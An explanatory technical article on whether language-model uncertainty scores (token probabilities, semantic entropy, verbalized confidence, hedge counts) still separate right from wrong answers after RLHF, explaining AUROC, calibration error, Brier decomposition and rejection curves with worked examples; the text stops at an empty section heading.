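# Whether uncertainty scores still detect wrong answers after RLHF

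## What alignment tuning is and how a model's uncertainty is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Companies that build chat assistants train such a model further so that it follows instructions, gives answers people like and solves problems correctly. This further training, in any form, is called alignment tuning. It often makes the model more confident in its answers than their accuracy justifies. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports this overconfidence in an assistant trained at the AI company Anthropic, and *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports it in the chat version of Meta's Llama 2.

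Confidence scores can be judged on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and on discrimination, how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, but its wrong answers tend to get 93% confidence and its right ones 97%. Anyone who takes those scores at face value will be misled, but a user who knows the pattern can still sort the answers by score and distrust the lowest. If tuning makes a model overconfident, whether its scores still detect wrong answers therefore depends on discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

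Testing whether uncertainty scores still detect a tuned model's wrong answers requires a set of its answers, each marked correct or wrong and given an uncertainty score. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and they do not all measure the same thing.

### Token probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, word pieces that often run to three or four characters. At each step the model computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

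$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The user or the provider sets the temperature $T$. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of an answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

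### From base model to assistant

**Pretraining** adjusts the model to raise the probability of whatever token comes next in a huge collection of text. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text. For example, if one word follows a certain opening 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time, the best probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to answer requests.

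**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model with the same loss, but on examples of requests with good replies. Vicuna, for instance, is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT.

In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. This objective no longer trains the model to match frequencies. Tian and colleagues write that it encourages the model to move probability onto the most preferred answers. In the 70/30 case above, a model that always gives the more popular answer can earn more reward than one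 that splits 70/30.

**Direct preference optimization**, or DPO, uses the same kind of preference pairs but drops the reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how closely the two stay together. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

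**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** uses a program instead of human preferences to set the reward. The model attempts a math problem or writes code, and the program rewards it if the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. In the basic version, the reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model would give every time.

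Developers usually apply these stages in sequence. Llama 2 Chat, the tuned model in several experiments on this question, went through supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. Comparing it with the Llama 2 base model therefore measures the combined effect of both stages, even when researchers label the two columns "base" and "RLHF".

### Deciding which answers are correct

Labelling a multiple-choice answer right or wrong is trivial, since it only requires comparing the letter with the answer key. Mathematics and code are nearly as easy to label. Kadavath and colleagues took the number after a fixed marker as the final answer to each grade-school maths problem, and ran the model's programs against tests.

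Free-form answers are harder to grade because the dataset may store only a short reference answer, such as a name, while the model replies with a sentence. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score against the reference exceeded 0.3. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The researchers checked this rule by grading 200 answers by hand. It matched the hand grades for 96% of answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 89% on CoQA, where each question is about a supplied passage.

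*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule called fuzzy exact match, which counts an answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Human graders marked 87.5% of 200 TriviaQA answers correct, compared with 85.0% under fuzzy exact match and 14.5% under strict word-for-word matching. The strict rate was so low because a model that replies in sentences almost never gives the reference answer alone.

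To grade answers, Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 whether the model's answer meant the same as the reference. They used GPT-4 on TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human grader there. All of these grading rules produce some errors, and errors that affect base and tuned models unevenly can distort a comparison between them.

Studies also differ in which answer is graded. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generated one answer at a temperature of 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt, and graded only that one. They computed the uncertainty from ten more answers generated at temperature 1. Kadavath and colleagues mostly graded individual answers drawn at temperature 1. An uncertainty score may therefore apply to one particular answer, or to the question, as a measure of how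 much the model's answers to it vary.

### Scores from a single answer

**Maximum softmax probability** suits multiple-choice questions. The model sees the options with letters attached, and the experimenter reads the probability of each letter as the next token, usually rescaled so that the letters sum to one:

$$u = 1 - \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 to options A to D, its answer is A, its confidence is 0.70 and its uncertainty is 0.30. Kadavath and colleagues point out that without the letters, the same option can be written in many ways, such as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", and its probability is split among them.

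**Sequence negative log-likelihood** extends the idea to written answers. It is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer:

$$u = -(\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $q_l$ is the probability that the model gave to the token at position $l$, given the question and the earlier tokens, written $s_{<l}$. The three-token answer with probability 0.36 scores 1.02 (using natural logarithms, as throughout). Every extra token adds to the sum, so long answers look uncertain just because they are long. Many researchers therefore divide by the number of tokens, which gives 0.34 here. Kadavath and colleagues did so because harder programming tasks need longer programs, and the raw sum would have mixed up difficulty with length. Kuhn and colleagues note that dividing by length in effect assumes that uncertainty does not depend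 on length, and where the expected answer is a one- or two-word name, a long reply may itself be a bad sign. Farquhar and colleagues, who do normalize for length, concede that the practice has little theoretical backing.

**Token entropy** looks at the whole distribution at each position instead of the probability of the token that the model happened to write:

$$H_l = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid s_{<l}, x) \log p(v \mid s_{<l}, x)$$

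The score for an answer is the average of $H_l$ over its positions, or sometimes the largest value. A token with probability 0.5 has a negative log-likelihood of 0.69, however the other half of the probability is distributed. If a single rival holds that half, the entropy is also 0.69, but if fifty rivals hold 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65. Token entropy differs between these cases, but computing it requires the full list of probabilities, and commercial interfaces that return any probabilities often return only the top few.

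### Scores from repeated sampling

When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes name the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and at other times the wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions. Farquhar and colleagues use this example to explain what they call confabulation, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it depends on the random seed. A single answer doesn't reveal this dependence, but ten answers to the same question may.

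**Predictive entropy** is the entropy of the distribution over all complete answers. Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers draw $N$ of them and average their negative log-likelihoods:

$$\text{PE}(x) \approx \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_N}{N}$$

where $u_i$ is the negative log-likelihood of the $i$-th answer drawn.

Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question to test the idea that a model will answer consistently if it has learned the answer and give varied answers if it hasn't. The idea worked less well for code, because larger models often wrote many different programs that were all correct.

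Wording causes a similar problem in ordinary questions. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the capital of France. Say a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94, the same as if the second string were "Rome", even though the two Paris answers have a combined probability of 0.9. Merging them lowers the entropy to 0.33.

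**Semantic entropy** is that second calculation. After drawing the answers, the experimenter sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question; the question has to be part of the test, because the bare word "Paris" entails nothing by itself. Kuhn and colleagues used a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained to recognize entailment, for this step. On 300 hand-labelled cases from each dataset it judged sameness of meaning correctly about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. The probability of a group $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and the score is the entropy over groups:

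$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

The grouping step can separate answers that hardly conflict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one answer gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The procedure put these in separate groups and flagged the question as uncertain. Grouping accuracy also fell to 61% when Kuhn and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.5, because many of the answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage.

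**Sample agreement** needs the groups but no entropy. It is the share of the $M$ samples that mean the same as the answer under test, $\hat{y}$:

$$a = \frac{\left|\{\,j : s_j \text{ means the same as } \hat{y}\,\}\right|}{M}$$

Agreement $a$ is a confidence score, and $1 - a$ is the corresponding uncertainty score. Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers and used the most common one as $\hat{y}$. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled sixteen and excluded refusals and answers that were cut off at the length limit.

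### A worked example

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Six replies, in various wordings, give Canberra, three give Sydney and one gives Melbourne. Grouped by meaning, the replies form three groups, with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

If the answer under test is Canberra, the agreement is 0.6. The entropy of the frequencies is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

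The value ranges from 0, when all ten replies agree, to $\ln 10 = 2.30$, when all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, divides the value by that maximum to get a number between 0 and 1, which would be 0.39 here.

Farquhar and colleagues call this simple version discrete semantic entropy. They needed it because GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time. Their main version weights each reply by its likelihood. Suppose the length-normalized likelihood is 0.8 for each Canberra reply, 0.5 for each Sydney reply and 0.3 for the Melbourne one. The group totals are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.3. The method divides these by their sum, 6.6, to get shares of 0.73, 0.23 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.71 because the Canberra replies have higher likelihoods than the others, a difference that the simple version ignores. The benchmark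 *OpenHalDet* (2026) likewise sums sample weights within each group.

The name "semantic entropy" covers a further formula, and for tuned models the difference is not a detail. Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy by averaging over the groups found, without rescaling the group probabilities to sum to one:

$$\text{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_i \mid x)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of groups. Tomani and colleagues give the same formula. Their values show that it behaves differently from an entropy over a handful of groups: the tuned Llama 2 averaged 6.96 on answerable questions that it got wrong, and an ordinary entropy could reach that level only with more than a thousand groups. Now consider a question on which all ten replies agree. The count version and the rescaled version both give exactly 0, for every such question, so they cannot rank one above another.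 The unscaled average gives minus the logarithm of the single group's probability, which still varies from question to question. If tuning makes models repeat themselves, the choice of formula decides whether any ranking is left among the unanimous cases.

As Matta and colleagues spell out, all scores in this family assume that the model produces each answer about as often as it "believes" that answer to be true. The spread of sampled answers comes from a random number generator working on the model's output probabilities, so it can be read as doubt about the world only if this assumption holds. Pretraining gives some reason to think it does, at least where the text reflects what is known, but training that rewards preferred answers gives much less.

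### Scores from the model's own verdict

**The probability of "True"** comes from a second question. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model the original question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of the "True" option as the next token. Other researchers ask for "Yes" or "No". Matta and colleagues use a rescaled form, which ignores any probability that leaks to other tokens:

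$$c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

In a variant, the prompt first lists several of the model's own sampled answers. For a question about the third president of the United States, the list might contain Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each, and the model then judges whether "James Monroe" is correct. The list helped more on tasks with short answers than on tasks with long ones, such as code. Kadavath and colleagues also put solved examples before the question, which made the probabilities much better calibrated. Farquhar and colleagues used up to twenty examples with their true labels when they tested the method. They count it as partly supervised because, unlike the sampling scores, it then depends on someone knowing the right answers to similar questions.

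**Verbalized confidence** is a number that the model writes out. Tian and colleagues asked the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. In other versions, they asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, or for the answer first and the probability in a later turn. They also tried having the model use phrases instead of numbers, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted each phrase to a number using either a survey in which 123 people had said what probability such expressions convey, or the model's measured accuracy on held-out questions when it used that phrase.

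A verbalized confidence score is generated text, so tuning shapes it directly, as it does the rest of the model's writing, and it may not match the model's token probabilities. It also tends to be coarse. In tests on a Qwen reasoning model, Matta and colleagues found that nearly all the stated confidences were at extreme values, as were the rescaled probabilities of "True". When answers have identical scores, the scores can't show which one to distrust.

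**A count of hedge words** measures uncertainty without asking the model an extra question. Tomani and colleagues counted how many words and phrases from an existing list, such as "perhaps" and "maybe", appear in each reply, and called the result In-Dialogue Uncertainty. They argue that people in conversation signal doubt this way without being asked, and that tuning on human preferences may train a model to do the same. The count is crude because a long reply has more room for hedges than a short one, and some hedges may express politeness rather than doubt.

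Which of these scores a study can use often depends on its access to the model. Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of "True" by sampling because the closed commercial models they tested did not disclose it. Compute also matters. Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as writing one, and the grouping step compares up to 45 pairs of answers in both directions, although Kuhn and colleagues found that these comparisons take little compute relative to the sampling. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy to reduce the compute needed.

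| Score | What it requires | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probabilities of the option letters | None |
| Sequence negative log-likelihood | Probabilities of the written tokens | 1 |
| Token entropy | Full distribution at every position | 1 |
| Predictive entropy | Probabilities of the written tokens | About 10; up to 200 |
| Semantic entropy, likelihood-weighted | Probabilities of the written tokens, and an entailment model | About 10 |
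| Semantic entropy from counts | Text only, and an entailment model | About 10 |
| Sample agreement | Text only, and a judge of equivalence | 10 to 16 |
| Probability of "True" | Probabilities of two tokens in a second query | 1, or 5 with alternatives listed |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | 1, plus a few tokens |
| Hedge-word count | Text only, and a word list | 1 |

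## How AUROC is computed and why it differs from calibration

The simplest way to use any of these scores is to pick a threshold, accept the answers whose confidence reaches it, and set the rest aside. AUROC summarizes how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones across all possible thresholds.

### The ROC curve

Suppose a base model answers five questions. Its three correct answers have confidences of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and its two wrong answers have confidences of 0.65 and 0.30. A user who sets the threshold at 0.62 accepts two of the three correct answers and one of the two wrong ones.

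Those two fractions have names. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that pass the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that pass it. Write $c_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a threshold $\tau$, the rates are

$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\ y_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : y_i = 1\}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\ y_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : y_i = 0\}}$$

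*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) defines them this way. A good threshold has a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate. Lowering the threshold can only raise both, because it lets in more answers of each kind. In the example, the answers enter one at a time:

| Threshold lowered to | Answer that enters | True positive rate | False positive rate |
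|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Correct | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.70 | Correct | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.65 | Wrong | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.60 | Correct | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that no answer passes, and ends at the top right, where every answer passes. In this example, the curve has a height of 2/3 over the left half of the plot and 1 over the right half. The AUROC is the area under the curve, which is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

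Papers differ on which answers count as "positive". *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) uses the correct ones, as above. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. The AUROC is the same either way, because reversing both the labels and the order of the scores leaves every comparison unchanged. But the true and false positive rates change meaning. A true positive rate of 0.9 can mean that 90% of correct answers pass, or that the score flags 90% of wrong ones.

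### Counting pairs

The area under the curve is the share of all correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. Each wrong answer that enters moves the curve to the right by one divided by the number of wrong answers. The height of the curve at that step is the share of correct answers that have already entered, which are the ones with higher confidence than this wrong answer. Adding up the areas of these steps averages that share over all wrong answers, which gives the share of pairs ranked correctly.

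The five answers form 3 × 2 = 6 such pairs. Only one is in the wrong order, the correct answer at 0.60 against the wrong one at 0.65, so the AUROC is again 5/6. In general, let $W$ be the number of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, and $T$ the number of pairs with equal confidence. With $n_+$ correct answers and $n_-$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{W + T/2}{n_+ \, n_-}$$

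Statisticians know this quantity as the Mann-Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic, which they use to test whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the connection for radiologists, whose two groups were patients with and without a disease. They stressed that the result needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, so AUROC applies equally to a probability, an entropy or a count of hedge words. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, used the Mann-Whitney test to check whether a chat model's AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

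The $T/2$ in the formula counts each tied pair as half a correctly ordered pair. This is because answers with identical scores enter together when the threshold drops, so the curve climbs along a slanted line. In an example from Hanley and McNeil, one reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 58 normal and 51 abnormal cases make 2,958 pairs, of which 310 were tied. The area was 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911, and Hanley and McNeil attribute the difference to the coarseness of the scale.

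The same problem is worse in language models that state their confidence in a few round numbers. On a set of short factual questions, Matta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.825 for sample agreement in their Qwen reasoning model, but only 0.559 for verbalized confidence and 0.596 for the probability of "True", the two scores that cluster at extreme values. Ties and near-ties probably explain part of the gap, although a finer scale would help only if the model could make finer distinctions in its confidence.

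An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one, so a threshold can separate them perfectly. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A score that works well on half of the questions and backwards on the other half can also give 0.5, so that value does not prove that a score contains no information. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than correct ones. Reversing such a score turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, but a user needs graded answers to know that it should be reversed.

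The share of wrong answers that an uncertainty score detects depends on the threshold, and on how many correct answers the user is willing to reject along with them. An AUROC of 0.83 therefore does not mean that the score detects 83% of wrong answers.

### Changing the numbers without changing the order

Now suppose developers tune the model. It still gets three of the five questions right, but its correct answers now have confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, and its wrong ones 0.96 and 0.90. One of the six pairs is in the wrong order, with the correct answer at 0.95 and the wrong one at 0.96, so the AUROC is still 5/6. Accuracy is also unchanged at 0.60, but mean confidence has risen from 0.63 to 0.954, so it now exceeds accuracy by 35 points instead of 3.

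The example is an instance of a general result that Song, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*. If a function $g$ is strictly increasing, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output, then applying it to every score leaves AUROC unchanged. The numbers of well-ordered and tied pairs stay the same because $g(c_i) > g(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i > c_j$, and $g(c_i) = g(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i = c_j$.

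Calibration has no such protection. Take the function

$$g(c) = 1 - \varepsilon(1 - c)$$

with $\varepsilon$ a small positive number. It is strictly increasing, and it squeezes all confidences into the range from $1 - \varepsilon$ to 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a confidence of 0.30 becomes 0.993 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.999. If the model is right only 1% of the time, nearly every answer now comes with a confidence about 99 points too high, yet AUROC is what it was before. It could even be 1.

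The function has to be *strictly* increasing. If a program displayed every confidence of 0.95 or more as "at least 95%", four of the tuned model's five answers would be tied. Three of the six pairs would then each count as half, and AUROC would fall from 0.83 to 0.75. Song and colleagues also note this exception.

The result also shows which scores from the previous section give the same AUROC. The probability of a whole answer and its negative log-likelihood do, once the order is reversed, because the logarithm is strictly increasing. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens can change the AUROC, because answers differ in length. For multiple-choice questions, Brom (2026) proves in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the highest option probability and the entropy over the options always rank answers alike when there are two options, but can rank them differently when there are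 three or more. For example, option probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 indicate more certainty than 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0 when measured by the maximum, but less when measured by entropy (1.18 against 0.69).

If tuning only applied an increasing function to a model's confidence scores, it could ruin calibration without changing AUROC. Real tuning may also change how the scores rank the answers, and then AUROC can go up or down.

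### Calibrated scores that detect nothing

A score can also be perfectly calibrated without helping to identify which answers are wrong. Matta and colleagues consider a score that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. Three of the five answers above are correct, so each would get 0.60, and the score would be perfectly calibrated. But all six pairs would be ties, so AUROC would be 0.5.

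Matta and colleagues add that a score is calibrated only relative to a particular set of questions. Suppose half the test set is history, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half is chemistry, where it is right 30% of the time. A constant score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated on the whole set but off by 30 points on each subject.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of the mismatch. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

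$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into bin $b$, where the accuracy is $\text{acc}_b$ and the average confidence is $\text{conf}_b$. Brom uses fifteen bins of equal width, and Plaut and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Matta and colleagues use twenty bins of equal width and take the root mean square of the gaps between accuracy and confidence instead of their mean.

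The choice of bins can change ECE a lot. The base model in the example has an ECE of 0.03 with a single bin, 0.09 with two bins split at 0.5, and 0.19 with ten equal bins. Most of the increase comes from bins that hold a single answer, whose accuracy can only be 0 or 1. Brom warns that this biases ECE upwards when bins hold few answers. The tuned model's ECE is 0.354 in all three cases because its answers all land in the top bin.

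Wide bins can also hide errors. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that scores positive cases slightly above 0.5 and negative cases slightly below. The model ranks cases perfectly but is badly calibrated, since the events it rates at about 50% either always happen or never do. If half of the cases are positive, ten equal-width bins separate the two groups, and ECE is about 0.5. Fifteen equal-width bins put both groups in the middle bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so ECE is about 0.

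ECE isn't defined for several uncertainty scores. A semantic entropy of 0.90 or a count of three hedge words is not a probability, so there is no accuracy that it should match. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for similar reasons. A model's stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and sample agreement can take only a few values, but both may still rank answers well.

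### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is a common alternative to ECE that needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. On the five questions, the base model scores 0.155, the tuned model 0.347, and a constant confidence of 0.60 scores 0.240. The constant beats the tuned model even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, while the tuned model's scores order five of the six pairs correctly. Someone who looked only at Brier scores would wrongly conclude that tuning had made the confidence scores less useful than a constant.

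The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the ingredients. Group the answers by confidence, so that group $k$ holds the $n_k$ answers with confidence $P_k$, and let $a_k$ be the accuracy in that group and $a$ the overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(P_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

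Reliability corresponds to calibration. It is a squared version of the gap that ECE measures, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution relates to discrimination, since it is large when accuracy differs widely between confidence levels. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call these two terms miscalibration and discrimination. The last term depends only on how often the model is right, not on its uncertainty about any particular answer.

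Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive account. The reliability term is how much the Brier score improves when each confidence is replaced with the actual accuracy of its group. The resolution term is how much better these corrected confidences score than a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that other measures that reward honest probabilities split in the same way.

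Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 easy for it and 50 hard. It gets 40 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones right. The table compares four ways of assigning confidence to the two groups.

| Confidence on easy / hard questions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
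| 0.60 / 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Inflating the scores between the first and second rows raises the Brier score by 0.15. The whole increase comes from the reliability term, and resolution and AUROC do not change. In the last row, the model is more confident on the questions it gets wrong more often. AUROC falls to 0.29, but resolution is still 0.04 because it measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, regardless of which group has the higher confidence. Resolution and AUROC both measure discrimination, but neither can replace the other.

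The three-part split of the Brier score is awkward to apply to token probabilities, which rarely repeat. If every answer has its own confidence value, every group holds one answer, and resolution reaches its maximum however poor the scores are. Researchers therefore bin the values first. Siegert explains that after binning, the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

Experiments show that calibration-sensitive measures and ranking can diverge. Song and colleagues built a system that updates its estimate of a model's success while the model is still working on a problem. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the version that used only a numerical score improved the Brier score by 0.182 over a simpler method, but its AUROC was 0.107 below that of the best competing method.

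### Accuracy after rejecting the least certain answers

An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as a user withholds more and more of them, starting with the least confident. The curve begins at the accuracy over all answers. *CUSP* (2026) credits it to work by Nadeem and colleagues in 2009.

In the five-question example, accuracy is 0.60 when all answers are kept. Rejecting one answer gives 0.75, rejecting two gives 0.67, and rejecting three or four gives 1. Accuracy dips at two rejections because the correct answer scored 0.60 is rejected before the wrong one scored 0.65. The base and tuned models have the same curve because it depends only on the order of the answers. For the same reason, rescaling the scores does not change the area under the curve, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) notes.

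That area is the average accuracy over all rejection levels. With $A_k$ the accuracy after rejecting the $k$ least confident of $n$ answers,

$$\text{AURAC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} A_k$$

which is 0.80 here. A perfect ranking of the same five answers would reach 0.87. Papers compute the area in slightly different ways. The rule in *CUSP* joins the points with straight lines and stops at the last remaining answer, which would give 0.64 for these five, although the difference shrinks as the number of answers grows.

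Some researchers plot the error rate instead of accuracy, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* does (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, is 1 minus the AURAC defined above, so it is 0.20 in the example, and lower is better.

Unlike AUROC, these areas depend heavily on how accurate the model is. A model that is right 90% of the time has an expected AURAC of 0.90 even with random scores, above the 0.80 in the example. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) therefore compares the area with the model's original accuracy. AUROC does not change if the test set contains ten copies of every correct answer, because the share of well-ordered pairs stays the same. *PredictaBoard* (2025) cites this as an advantage of AUROC when comparing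 models that differ in accuracy, though such a comparison can still mislead if tuning changes which questions the model gets wrong.

The same indifference to accuracy limits what AUROC can promise a user. At a given point on the ROC curve, the accuracy among accepted answers is

$$\frac{a \cdot \text{TPR}}{a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, 97% of the accepted answers are correct, but if it is right 30% of the time, only 63% are.

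Two scores can have the same AUROC on the same answers but give different accuracy when a user keeps only the most confident ones. Suppose one score ranks five answers from most to least confident as correct, wrong, correct, correct, wrong, and another ranks them as correct, correct, wrong, wrong, correct. Each score puts two of the six correct-wrong pairs in the wrong order, so both have an AUROC of 0.67. A user who keeps the top two answers gets 50% accuracy with the first score and 100% with the second. A user who keeps the top four gets 75% with the first and 50% with the second.

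AURC distinguishes these two cases, at 0.30 for the first and 0.25 for the second, because it is a weighted sum of errors that gives the most weight to the most confident ones, as *UtilityBench* (2026) shows. With five answers, an error at the top of the ranking adds 0.46 to the area and one at the bottom adds 0.04. But *UtilityBench* also proves that no measure computed only from the order of right and wrong answers can reflect differences in how harmful the errors are, so a misremembered film title counts the same as a wrong drug dose at the same rank.

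Finally, AUROC does not indicate where to put the threshold. In the first example, a user of the base model with a threshold of 0.80 accepts one answer, which is correct. A user of the tuned model with the same threshold accepts all five, two of which are wrong, and would have to raise the threshold to about 0.98 to get the base model's result. If the score were calibrated, as Plaut and colleagues point out, accepting only answers with a confidence above 95% would keep the error rate at or below 5%. Without calibration, the user has to choose the threshold from graded answers, and that choice can go wrong even when the ranking is good. Brom measured AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96 for models that assign probabilities to a list of options supplied by the user. When he simply took the threshold at which accuracy in a sample of graded answers reached the target, it did not reliably deliver that accuracy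 on new questions from the same population in 147 of 190 evaluations.

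## Multiple-choice tests of tuned models

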